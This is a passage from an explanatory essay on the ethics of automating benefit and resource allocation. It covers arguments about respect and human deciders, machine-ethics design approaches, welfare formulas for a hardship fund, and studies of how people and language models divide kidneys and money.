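The software could instead make every decision, with a person reviewing any case at the applicant's request. If 1,000 people ask, including 240 of the 300 with unusual circumstances, and the officials are no better than before, they correct 120 decisions and spoil 38. Total mistakes fall from 300 to 218. If fewer than 91 of the 1,000 had unusual circumstances, the reviews would add more mistakes than they corrected. That could happen if the people with the most unusual circumstances were also the least likely to ask, so an office that relies on requests should probably also select some unusual files for review itself.

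### Being judged by someone who could be in your place

The argument from respect applies even to correct decisions:

1. Institutions owe respect to the people whose lives they decide about, whatever the result.
2. Part of that respect is giving the decision to someone who could imagine being in their place.
3. Automated decision systems cannot imagine being in anyone's place.
4. So an automated decision denies people some of the respect they are owed, even when it is correct.

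Semler's thesis offers one explanation of what people would lose. Camilla, an executive, must dismiss one of two employees, and her company lets her delegate the choice. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager or use an AI system. Semler stipulates that there is a right answer and that the assistant manager and the AI system would both find it and give good reasons. The coin is plainly unacceptable. Semler argues that the AI system is unacceptable too, because the choice should be the action of someone capable of wronging the person dismissed.

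Suppose Fabiana is chosen and believes the choice was a mistake. If the assistant chose her, she can accuse him of treating her unjustly and demand an apology or compensation. If software chose her, it can only have harmed her, as the wind harms a man it knocks over. Semler argues that the possibility of being wronged has value, even though being harmed without being wronged seems better, because a right to a fair decision means little if nobody could violate it. Similarly, someone who never makes promises never breaks one, but their friends lose the benefit of having promises made to them.

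Fabiana could still complain that Camilla wronged her by handing the choice to software. Semler thinks this complaint is about the wrong thing, since Fabiana objects to losing her job, not to the method. That answer works less well for institutions. When a company adopts a system's output as its decision, the company has dismissed Fabiana, and she can say it did so unjustly. The Dutch parents had a complaint against the state even though each official followed the rule as the courts then interpreted it. Fabiana needs someone with authority to hear her complaint, admit the company's fault and put it right. Automating the decision doesn't prevent a company from providing this, and many companies fail to provide it even when a person decides.

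Semler accepts that delegating low-stakes decisions is harmless, such as letting an AI calendar decide which meetings come first. *A moral companion* reports that in the 1960s the AI researcher Donald Michie observed that drivers would prefer a traffic light to a policeman directing traffic, because they could trust it to be fair. Drivers don't feel insulted that a red light doesn't consider their reasons for hurrying. Most people feel the same about decisions on parking permits or small refunds, and requiring a personal hearing for each would mainly waste their time.

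However, the seriousness of a decision depends on whom it affects. A month of South Africa's relief grant is worth less than some people spend on a parking fine, but for an applicant with no other income it may determine whether there is food. If respect requires a human decider only in serious cases, an agency must judge seriousness by the applicant's circumstances, not by the amount of money.

An unsympathetic official poses a greater difficulty for premise 2. If "could imagine" means only that the official is able to imagine the claimant's life, then an official who rejects a claim in ten seconds, without a thought for the claimant, shows as much respect as one who reads every page, which is hard to believe. If it means that the official actually imagines the claimant's life, many human decisions fail the test, and the argument counts against hurried offices as much as automated ones.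 People heard Lehn Straub's appeal, and he still thought it had been pointless.

A decider's capacity to feel has some value even when it goes unused. A claimant can resent a callous official's indifference because the official could have cared, and a colleague or superior can shame the official out of it, which is impossible with a formula. But this helps only claimants who know who decided and can reach someone willing to listen, so a signature from an anonymous official gives them very little.

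Danielsen describes how one of Germany's largest banks introduced a system called CleverLoan to approve or refuse loans to private customers. Branch staff had previously advised customers, decided whether to lend and set the terms. CleverLoan's decisions were final, and staff could only pass them on. The bank got the higher profits and lower default rates it wanted, but Danielsen argues that staff could no longer exercise responsibility or care towards their customers. They could still sympathize with a customer who was refused, but their sympathy could not affect the loan. Having a kind person deliver an automated decision therefore does little to show customers respect unless that person can reopen the decision.

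Some roles may need a feeling person for another reason. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) asks whether people should still prefer human deciders if machines became competent moral agents without feelings. Semler says they should where the decision depends on a relationship, or on holding someone responsible. Semler contrasts a mechanic deciding whether to move a customer up the queue so that she can get home to her sick cat with a military commander deciding whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her. The customer needs a fair hearing for her reasons, while the soldier also has a bond with the commander. Most loan and benefit decisions resemble the mechanic's, because the official and the applicant have never met, but an assessor who visits the same disabled man every year is closer to the commander.

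### Is a show of empathy enough?

A language model can tell a refused applicant that it understands how worrying the refusal must be. Those words may encourage the applicant to explain more, which could improve the decision, and they may also be comforting. But if they are meant to assure the applicant that the decider cares, then according to Véliz they are false.

Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue that software cannot feel the empathy that good medical care involves, and so cannot replace the people who do. Their case is strong where the feeling is part of the service, since a frightened patient may want company as well as information. It is weaker for a loan application, where the applicant mainly wants a fair answer and could do without the lender's empathy.

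Defenders of displayed empathy have two better arguments than that people like it. One comes from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Semler discusses. People never see each other's feelings directly and treat one another according to how they appear, so they could reasonably treat machines the same way. Semler objects that behaviour is good evidence of feeling in humans because we already know that other humans can feel. Without that knowledge, the same behaviour is much weaker evidence. If Bert only pretends to love Ernie, even a convincing performance does not make the relationship genuine.

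The other reply is that some responses can serve their purpose without feeling. The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have something that works like guilt. It can accept fault, compensate the people it harmed and change whatever caused the harm. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* similarly proposes that military robots should be able to interpret people's blame and respond to it. A benefits system that responded to complaints in this way would be better than one that felt sorry but carried on as before.

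Semler grants that functional guilt is useful but thinks it leaves something out. After an oil spill, a company can pay and review its safety procedures, yet people also want somebody to feel bad about what happened. The same is true when people are wrongly billed for a debt. Most victims care more about refunds and a corrected program than about anyone's state of mind, but an apology is partly a report of how the speaker feels, so an apology issued by software is partly false. The apology should come from a person who had some part in the decision.

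An automated letter or chatbot that expresses empathy deceives applicants if it lets them believe that a person has read their case. Telling applicants that the system is automated removes that false belief but may leave others. People who use Replika, a companion chatbot, often know that it has no feelings and say that their relationship with it matters to them anyway. Semler thinks that their emotions are genuine though the relationship is not. But Replika users have chosen the chatbot and are not asking it to decide a claim. Someone applying for housing has less choice, and might reasonably take a warm reply as a sign that the claim is going well. The reply then misleads them about the decision, even if they know that it came from a machine.

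Human officials also use polite formulas, and few readers suppose that a clerk who writes "we regret to inform you" is sad. An institution can avoid most of the trouble by having the system acknowledge facts instead of professing feelings. Unlike "I feel for you," the statement "You told us that your aide leaves on Friday, and we have counted this as urgent" can be true even if the system feels nothing, and the applicant can check it. Expressions of sympathy are more dangerous when they come from a lender that wants borrowers to accept expensive terms, because they gain trust that the lender may not deserve.

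### Which arguments could support a ban?

Only the moral agency argument, with its strict first premise, would rule out every morally important automated decision. It would also rule out the clerk's table and the hospital's lottery, which is a good reason to reject the premise. Semler concludes more narrowly that delegating difficult, high-stakes decisions is wrong, except perhaps in some cases, such as tragic choices where any decider would do some wrong. But other reasons can outweigh even a serious objection to a method. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow that autonomous weapons could be justified if they made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers. If software wrongly refused 5 in every 100 eligible people and officials wrongly refused 20, the case for banning the software would have to be strong enough to justify 15 more wrongful refusals per 100 eligible people.

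The argument from the particular case supports requiring that someone or something be able to notice an unusual circumstance and have the power to depart from the usual result. That decider does not need to feel, so the case for making it a human weakens as software gets better at reading and asking questions. For now, people also have the advantage of making different mistakes from the system they are checking.

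Respect for the people affected supports something closer to a choice between human and automated deciders than a total ban on automation. Semler says people may waive their claim to a decider who can wrong them, and that the person affected should make this decision, not the institution. An applicant who dreads explaining a debt to a stranger could prefer software, while another could ask for a person. A total ban would deny the first applicant software for the sake of the second.

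The moral agency and respect arguments both depend on the claim that machines feel nothing, and would need rethinking if machines ever did. On Véliz's account, a machine that could feel might be a moral agent, but she points out that people would then presumably have to treat it as one and respect its rights. An agency could no longer simply buy such a machine to work through a backlog of claims. If Semler is right that moral agency doesn't require feeling, machines might become moral agents without raising that problem, but they still couldn't feel remorse for refusing someone unjustly.

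## How are moral principles built into allocation systems?

A clerk's table of allowances has no feelings, but it reflects a moral principle that the people who drew it up had in mind. The field of machine ethics studies how to give machines such principles. Its researchers disagree about how much moral reasoning a machine should do and whether the machine's principles should come from a theory or from people's judgements of particular cases.

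### Four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor (2006) sorted machines into four kinds in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions help or harm people, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design, like a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent has general principles and interprets them to fit different situations. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as a normal adult does.

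South Africa's bank check is an ethical impact agent. It would be an implicit ethical agent if its designers made it wait for an explanation before refusing anyone over a single unusual deposit. An explicit ethical agent would have a principle about why income matters, and could infer from it that a loan does not make anyone richer.

Moor thinks designers should aim for explicit agents, which he argues in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* would not need to be conscious. A chess program plays well without being conscious because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it well. The comparison is limited because the rules of chess determine who won, while people can disagree about whether a fund divided its money well even after seeing all the results. Because people disagree about ethics, Moor would judge a machine mainly by its justifications, not by how often it agrees with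 people.

His example is disaster relief. He calls the human response to Hurricane Katrina, which devastated New Orleans in 2005, dangerously incompetent, and thinks software might one day choose whom to help first more competently and fairly. He concedes that a machine without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs. He proposes giving it a theory of those needs, including the behaviour that reveals them, so that it could infer them without feeling empathy. This would substitute for cognitive empathy. Even a simple version, such as a list of answers that are meaningless for someone who cannot walk, could have helped Doug Straub's assessor.

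### Should anyone build moral machines?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that nobody has given a good reason to build machines that reason morally, and that companies should not develop them commercially until someone does. They reject the common claim among machine ethicists that such machines are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals and other places where lives are at stake. A machine can work in these places, they argue, without having a moral role there. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to make it safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack, and the operator decides what to do.

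Some critics object to giving machines moral reasoning to prevent accidents. Manufacturers make lawn mowers safe by fitting guards, and people can restrict an unpredictable machine to settings where it can do little harm. If a company calls a machine "moral" when it is only safe, people may come to believe that it cares about them.

These arguments are stronger against robots that share a room with people than against systems that divide money. A guard on a lawn mower protects everyone, but no safety feature can make a fund of 300 meet every claim, so any rule for dividing it favours someone. Software that paid whoever applied first would also have a moral principle built in, though a poor one. The distinction between a setting and a role still helps an institution decide how much to delegate. The hardship fund could use software, as emergency operators use Corti, to work out what each principle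 implies for the three households, and leave the choice of principle to a person. The warning about the word "moral" is also fair, because a formula that favours the poor does not care about them and an agency should not suggest that it does.

### Theories, examples and mixtures of the two

Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach described three ways to build a moral machine in *Artificial morality* (2005), and Wallach and Allen developed the scheme in their book *Moral Machines*. A top-down design applies an ethical theory or a set of rules to the facts, a bottom-up design learns from examples, and a hybrid combines the two. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wallach and Allen aim for what they call functional morality, in which a machine adjusts its behaviour in light of the harm it may cause or the duties it may neglect, but does not have to be conscious.

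Rules can be enough when designers can foresee the situations. Yale Scientific gives the example of a robot caregiver whose designers expect some patients to refuse medication and can program a response. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* prefers such designs wherever the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial. Allocation is harder because people dispute the criteria. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) points out that ethicists support many theories and that these theories are too vague to program. A computer told to minimize harm, for example, might calculate that killing everyone would do so in the long run.

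A machine that learns from examples may pick up superficial features of the cases it has seen and then misjudge new ones. It may also be unable to explain why it ranked one patient above another.

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson tried to get the benefits of both approaches in a program called MedEthEx. It dealt with one kind of dilemma, in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons started from three duties that medical ethicists widely accept: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. They scored how far each option satisfied or violated each duty, and gave the program four cases in which ethicists agreed on the answer. The principle it found, which fitted all four cases, was that the worker should challenge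 the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause harm or a severe loss of benefit. Ethicists agreed with what the principle implied for the 14 remaining combinations of scores.

The principle is short enough for a patient to read and dispute, which is a great advantage over a model with thousands of parameters. But the method needs cases on which ethicists agree. They would probably agree that a moving letter is not a reason for the hardship fund to pay household C. They would split on how to weigh A's greater need against the fact that half of its grant goes to a creditor, and the program would then have only their disagreement to learn from.

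### A formula for the hardship fund

Economists who work top-down often use a social welfare function, a formula that ranks possible distributions by combining everyone's welfare into one number. A common one is

W = Σ *y*^(1 − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *y* is the income each household ends up with and *e* is the weight on the worst off. When *e* is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the sum of log *y* instead. The fund should choose whichever division of the 300 makes W largest.

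An extra pound for a household with income *y* adds *y*^(−*e*) to W, so a pound counts 2^*e* times as much for a household with half the income of another. It counts the same for everyone if *e* is 0, twice as much for the poorer household if *e* is 1, and four times as much if *e* is 2.

Household A has 200 a month left after rent, B has 400 and C has 900, but A keeps only half of any grant. The first pound would therefore add 0.5 × 200^(−*e*) if it went to A, 400^(−*e*) if it went to B and 900^(−*e*) if it went to C. The amount for A is 0.5 × 2^*e* times the amount for B, so the first pound goes to A when *e* is above 1 and to B when *e* is between 0 and 1. B and C tie when *e* is 0.

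Each extra pound counts for less as a household's income rises, so the fund may switch from one household to the other. With *e* = 2, it pays A until another pound would add as much to W if it went to B. If A's grant is *a* and B gets the rest, this happens when 0.5/(200 + *a*/2)² = 1/(700 − *a*)², so *a* ≈ 244.

| *e* | Grant to A | Grant to B | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 300 | 200 | 700 |
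| 1 | 150 | 150 | 275 | 550 |
| 2 | 244 | 56 | 322 | 456 |
| 6 | 300 | 0 | 350 | 400 |

C gets nothing in any row and keeps its 900.

Better data could change these grants. If it showed that the creditor took a third of A's grant instead of half, the first pound would go to A whenever *e* was above roughly 0.6. But data cannot settle which row is right. Two people could agree on every household's exact income and still disagree about the grants, because one thinks it wrong to spend money that mostly enriches a creditor and the other thinks it wrong to leave A on 200. A survey could show which value of *e* most people favour, but not whether they are right.

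The formula involves moral choices other than *e*. W leaves out how long a household has waited, what the fund promised it and whether it could have avoided its debts. Someone who thinks the three households deserve 100 each is appealing to equal treatment, and no positive value of *e* produces that result.

The designers also decide what counts as income, which determines whether C's letter can affect the allocation. Suppose C writes that it spends 600 a month on medicine, which the form doesn't ask about. If the fund subtracts that cost, C has 300 left, and with *e* = 0.5, C gets 200 and B gets 100. The split would be the same however well the letter was written.

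A top-down design can therefore represent compassion in the size of *e* and in the list of needs it deducts from income. It gives equal weight to people in the same position whether or not anyone has pictured them, which is what the children behind Sheri Summers in the queue needed. But if a designer set *e* to 0, the fund would give no weight to poverty, even though its arithmetic would still be correct.

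*New Policy Design for Food Accessibility to the People in Need* (2019) applies similar social welfare and poverty indices to food banks. In a simulated case study, its algorithm distributed food more fairly than current practice did, but the simulation relied on several assumptions because information was missing. The designers planned to ask the local food bank's management whether the results were sound.

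### Learning weights from people's choices

A bottom-up design derives its weights from judgements about cases. Freedman and colleagues tried this on kidney exchanges. A patient who needs a kidney may have a willing donor who is medically incompatible, so exchanges match several such pairs and swap the donors. Existing software finds the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several combinations often tie, and the software has to pick one.

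The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, which characteristics should and should not affect who gets a kidney. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. They then described eight imaginary patients who differed only in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and whether they had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose who should get a kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs. They picked the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94 per cent of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4 per cent.

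Freedman and colleagues turned choices into weights using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score *p* and predicts that people will choose *i* over *j* with probability *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). In their worked example, 63 of 100 people prefer patient *a* to *b*, 72 of 100 prefer *a* to *c*, and 58 of 100 prefer *b* to *c*. With *a*'s score set at 1, the best fit gives *b* 0.57 and *c* 0.40. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59. The predictions are close but not exact because two free scores cannot match all three results.

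The scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient over another, not how much more that patient matters. The healthy young patient scored 1 and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.24, but Freedman and colleagues deny that saving the first is four times as important. They therefore used the scores only to break ties, and never let them reduce the number of transplants. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, the most favoured patients were matched nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order made little difference, because only the order matters for most ties.

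The hardship fund could not avoid the problem so easily, because it has to decide how much each household gets. Suppose 100 people are asked who should get its first pound, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. If a Bradley–Terry model scores each household by how much the pound adds to W, then 0.5 × 2^*e* must equal 60/40, which makes *e* about 1.6. The fund would give A about 220 and B about 80. But perhaps 60 people wanted A to have everything and 40 wanted B to have everything, in which case the model would have turned their disagreement into a compromise that none of them chose.

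### Food donations in Pittsburgh

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) kept each person's views separate until the end. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers' time but favours wealthier areas, where donors tend to be. Lee and colleagues say that optimization alone cannot find the right balance between equity and efficiency, so they asked the people involved.

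Staff, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The options differed in travel time, local poverty, access to food, the number of weeks since the last donation and a few other factors. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, producing 23 in all. For every new donation, each model ranks all the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With three recipients, for example, the one a model ranks first gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none, and the recipient with the most points ranks first overall.

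Participants also wrote scoring rules directly, and these sometimes reflected different principles from the same person's choices between pairs. Many said that choosing between pairs felt emotional because they thought of real organisations, while one volunteer called writing rules "robotic". A staff member's rules favoured poor areas, but her choices gave more weight to travel time, and she decided that the choices were closer to what mattered in practice. One participant, who worked for a shelter and food pantry, trusted his own rules more than the model trained on his choices, although the model predicted his answers to new questions 90 per cent of the time and his rules only 76 per cent. Ten of the 15 people who compared the two preferred the trained model.

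Pairwise comparisons seem to encourage the empathy that Bloom distrusts, and scoring rules restrain it. There is no more reason to treat one result as the person's real view than the other. A designer who offers only one method affects the answer, so letting people see both and choose is a sensible precaution.

Lee and colleagues ran the combined system on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received least got about 5 per cent of the donations from the dispatchers and about 20 per cent from the system. Under the system, donations typically went to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6 per cent instead of 18.3, and the median journey fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The comparison doesn't test how recipients or volunteers would have responded to the new choices. Nearly all the participants wanted a dispatcher to keep the final say, and one said a computer wouldn't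 know that a particular recipient loves peaches and makes peach pies.

### A model of humanitarian judgement

*AllotNet*, which Mark Nowak of Conflux Laboratory published in November 2026, is a more elaborate attempt to learn from judgements. Nowak designed the model to decide who should get humanitarian aid first by learning from an online study called Allot. Participants face 27 dilemmas in which the budget never covers everyone, and each possible recipient has a name and a short history. Some dilemmas appear twice with the same numbers but a different presentation, so the study can measure how much a moving presentation changes people's choices, which is the effect C's letter would have on a caseworker.

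Software scores each option on seven ethical criteria, and the model adds up the weighted scores to get the option's value, *u*. The probability that someone chooses an option is exp(*u*) divided by the sum of exp(*u*) for all the options. If one of two options has a value one point higher, the model predicts that people will choose it about 73 per cent of the time. A small correction allows for patterns that simple addition misses.

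Nowak worried that a single set of weights would average away the differences between cultures and could produce a rule that none of them holds. AllotNet therefore has eight sets of weights and mixes them based on information about the participant, such as their language, country and assigned role in the study. The weights are easy to inspect, but outsiders can't yet learn what they refer to because Nowak is withholding the names of the seven criteria until August 2030, so that future participants don't know how their answers will be scored.

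A model of moral judgement can't be checked against known correct answers, so Nowak tested AllotNet on a simulated population whose preferences he had set in advance. The population completed 5.6 million sessions of the study, and AllotNet passed all 16 planned checks of whether it could recover those preferences from the choices. This is good evidence that the software works when people choose roughly as it assumes, but it doesn't show what real people think. Nowak has not trained AllotNet on real data, and only 12 people, all internal testers, had tried the study before its launch.

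Participants may favour people like themselves, so AllotNet estimates that bias separately and leaves it out when ranking real households. This feature is a hybrid because the weights come from people's choices, but a designer's principle overrides some of them. AllotNet detects favouritism by comparing participants' answers to optional identity questions with the recipient's identity, so if someone skips those questions, their favouritism could affect other weights.

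Under Nowak's rule, AllotNet may build a queue for a person to review but may never reject anyone. A fixed budget weakens this protection, because a household at the bottom of the queue gets no aid unless the reviewer moves it up. AllotNet ranks combinations of a household and an aid package by how much need each dollar would remove, so A might have the greatest need but rank below B because of its debt deduction. The fund's formula involves the same conflict between need and rank, but its *e* is a number that anyone can see and dispute.

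### A rule that wins votes

The previous three projects asked people to judge how to divide resources among others. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead asked people to judge a rule that would determine their own payments. Groups of four played an online investment game for real money. In each round, every player had some coins, and one player often had more than the other three. Each player decided how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among the players.

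Suppose the richest player puts in 4 of their 10 coins, and the other three each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund of 10 grows to 16. Equal shares would give everyone 4. A libertarian rule, which returns each person's own investment with its growth, would give the rich player 6.4 and the others 3.2 each. A liberal egalitarian rule, which pays people in proportion to the share of their own coins they put in, would give the rich player about 1.9 and the others about 4.7 each.

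The researchers trained software to imitate human players and their votes, then used it to train a rule that would win as many votes as possible. Real players tried the new rule and a rival and voted for the one they preferred. The new rule won 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. When the starting coins were most unequal, it was about as popular as the liberal egalitarian rule. The new rule also won 63 per cent of the votes against human referees who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. The referees gave too little to poorer players who contributed generously for their means.

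The winning rule mostly resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Players seem to like a rule that punishes people who take advantage of others. This is reasonable in the game, because everyone could have contributed more. In a benefits system, however, a carer who cannot take paid work might look the same as someone who chooses not to, and a rule trained on the game would treat both harshly. The carer could be treated more compassionately only if the designers added information about why people contribute little and the voters cared about the reason.

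Koster and colleagues warn that their method could let a majority disadvantage a minority. They present it as a way to discover policies that people might like, and reject the idea that software should make policy without human intervention.

### Whose judgements, and whose partiality?

The people affected by an allocation often have no part in the judgements that shape it.

| Source | Who judges | Are recipients among them? |
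|---|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues | Paid online workers | Not deliberately; the researchers say patients and donors should be, in real use |
| Lee and colleagues | Staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations | The organisations, but not the people who eat the food |
| *AllotNet* | Online volunteers, once the study has enough data | The study does not recruit vulnerable people |
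| Koster and colleagues | Players in the game | Yes |

Lee and colleagues left out the people who eat the food because the charity held no contact details for them and they generally didn't know how the deliveries worked, but planned to include them later. Those who did take part had unequal influence. They thought that the charity's staff should have 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. The staff's knowledge of the whole operation is a good reason to listen to them, but they also have an interest in keeping deliveries easy, and their models gave more weight to travel time than other participants' models did.

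Excluding recipients removes a source of self-interest, since someone hoping for a kidney has a reason to favour patients like themselves. But it also excludes the people most likely to know which needs a form leaves out. Meg Young, who studies public participation in technology, argues that developers should start from the problems that affected communities identify. Consulting these communities does not help if nothing happens afterwards, and *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part if repeated consultations bring no tangible results.

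Averaging many judgements roughly cancels errors in opposite directions, as when half the participants are slightly too generous to large families and half are slightly too harsh. But it preserves any partiality that most participants share. Suppose 80 of 100 participants belong to one ethnic group and 20 to another, and everyone counts their own group's welfare double. The average weight is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 for the larger group and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 for the smaller. A system that learned these averages would give a member of the larger group 1.5 times the weight of a member of the smaller group, although every participant was equally biased. With 50 participants from each group, the biases would cancel out.

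Recruiting equal numbers from each group is one remedy, but an institution can't do it for every characteristic. Freedman and colleagues instead left race out of the patients' descriptions so that the model could not learn to use it, though they accept that subtler bias may remain. Lee and colleagues didn't tell participants the organisations' addresses or types. Withholding such facts can prevent prejudice, but it may also hide needs. For example, someone who doesn't know that a recipient is a shelter can't consider what people without kitchens are able to eat.

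A hybrid design could protect minorities more directly by limiting the influence of the learned weights. The hardship fund might guarantee every household at least 300 a month where a grant can achieve this, and use participants' judgements to allocate the rest. A would then get 200, of which it would keep 100, whatever the participants preferred. B would get only the remaining 100, even if the participants favoured an *e* of 0.5, which would otherwise have left A with nothing from the fund.

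## How do language models divide scarce resources?

The hardship fund's formula gives household C the same grant however well C writes, but a language model would read C's letter. The model has no *e* that anyone can look up, because any weight it gives to poverty is spread across billions of numbers learned from text. It writes its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Rewording the question can also change the answer. The model will also give reasons, but these may not describe what produced the answer.

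Researchers have tested such models as allocators mostly on invented cases. Companies replace their models every few months, so the names and dates matter.

### Choosing between two kidney patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models dilemmas that earlier researchers had put to people. The models, all from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. In the main test, one kidney was available for two patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. Each model worked through the same 14 pairs 60 times.

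The models mostly agreed with the majority of people when the patients differed only in age or drinking, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less when the patients differed in number of dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer, the opposite of what most people chose.

Larger differences appeared when considerations conflicted. Dickerson and colleagues reused the eight patients from Freedman and colleagues' kidney study. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but some would pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. On this test, these models followed cruder rules than people did, although nobody had written those rules for them.

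The models also disagreed with themselves far less than people disagreed with one another. Across the 14 pairs, people went against the majority's choice 17.3 per cent of the time, while the models went against their own majority choice between 0.2 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.2 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the time. Such consistency might help among the disability judges in Dallas, who were supposed to be applying one law, but the people in the kidney study disagreed about what the rule should be. A hospital that relied on one model would settle that disagreement for every patient without anyone having debated it.

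When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in nearly every scenario and the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for instance as "Both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference.

Dickerson and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. They took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller open models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other ten. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, correctly predicted 58 per cent of the choices before fine-tuning and 77 per cent after. A decision tree, a simple sequence of yes-or-no tests, reached 78 per cent on the same data, and anyone could read its steps. The fine-tuned models also learned to flip coins, but often did so in the wrong cases. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than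 three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when they fine-tuned Phi-4 14B and Gemma 3 27B on people's judgements of fairness. The models improved mainly by giving the most common human answer, so minority views disappeared. Han and colleagues think the existing datasets of human judgements are too small to train the models to do better.

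### Holding patients responsible without penalizing them

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) reports tests of 12 mostly newer models. Seven were run with and without step-by-step reasoning before answering, which made 19 configurations. In the tests, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B drank heavily, took drugs or smoked.

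People and models rated B's responsibility for the habit almost identically, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they disagreed about who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6 per cent chose A, 3.2 per cent chose B and the rest preferred a random draw. Models that reasoned first chose A only 9.4 per cent of the time, and those that did not chose A 24.7 per cent of the time. Most configurations picked the random draw in nearly every trial, but Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to people but gave the kidney to B about a fifth of the time.

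This seems to contradict the earlier finding that models avoid coin flips. The difference comes from the patients, who in the earlier dilemmas varied in ways the models treated as relevant, such as age. Here they were identical except for B's habit, which the scenario stipulated made no medical difference. The wording doesn't explain the result, because Hosseini and colleagues got the same one when they repeated their question with "flip a coin" as the third option.

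A model that judges a patient responsible and then ignores that judgement could mislead doctors, who may see it assess responsibility much as they would and not notice that its recommendation rests on a different principle. The model's answer would also surprise most members of the public, though the principle behind it has respectable defenders. Philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls hold that people have an equal claim to essential goods whatever their past conduct. If the kidney would do each patient the same good, passing over B is a punishment, and a transplant ward has neither the evidence nor the authority of a court. The models were at least consistent. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the unfairness of allocating by habit at 5.6, while people rated it at 3.9. Most of the models that wrote out their reasoning acknowledged B's responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of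 equal treatment.

Whether B could have known the risk also affected the models' judgements more than people's. People's judgements hardly changed with B's access to health information, but the models assigned much less responsibility to B when B had no access. Models that answered without reasoning first chose A in 12.6 per cent of those cases, compared with 37.4 per cent when B had known the risk. This leniency would help patients from places where good health advice is scarce.

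### Splitting $10,000 among people who ask for help

These models don't treat people equally regardless of fault when they hand out money, which suggests that equal treatment isn't a settled principle for them. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, on appeals for help with rent, medical bills and education, modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns. One task was to divide $10,000 among several applicants.

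Lukk varied the cause of each applicant's need. In one set of rent appeals, the applicant had been laid off after weak sales, had quit hoping to find better work, or had been fired for missing shifts because of drinking. In another version, the applicant who drank had started treatment and was 30 days sober. On average across all the appeals, applicants whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than those whose need followed from their own choice. Applicants in the own-choice group received $691 more than those whose need had a stigmatized cause such as drinking, and a stated effort to recover added $795. These differences are large, since an equal split among the five applicants would give each $2,000.

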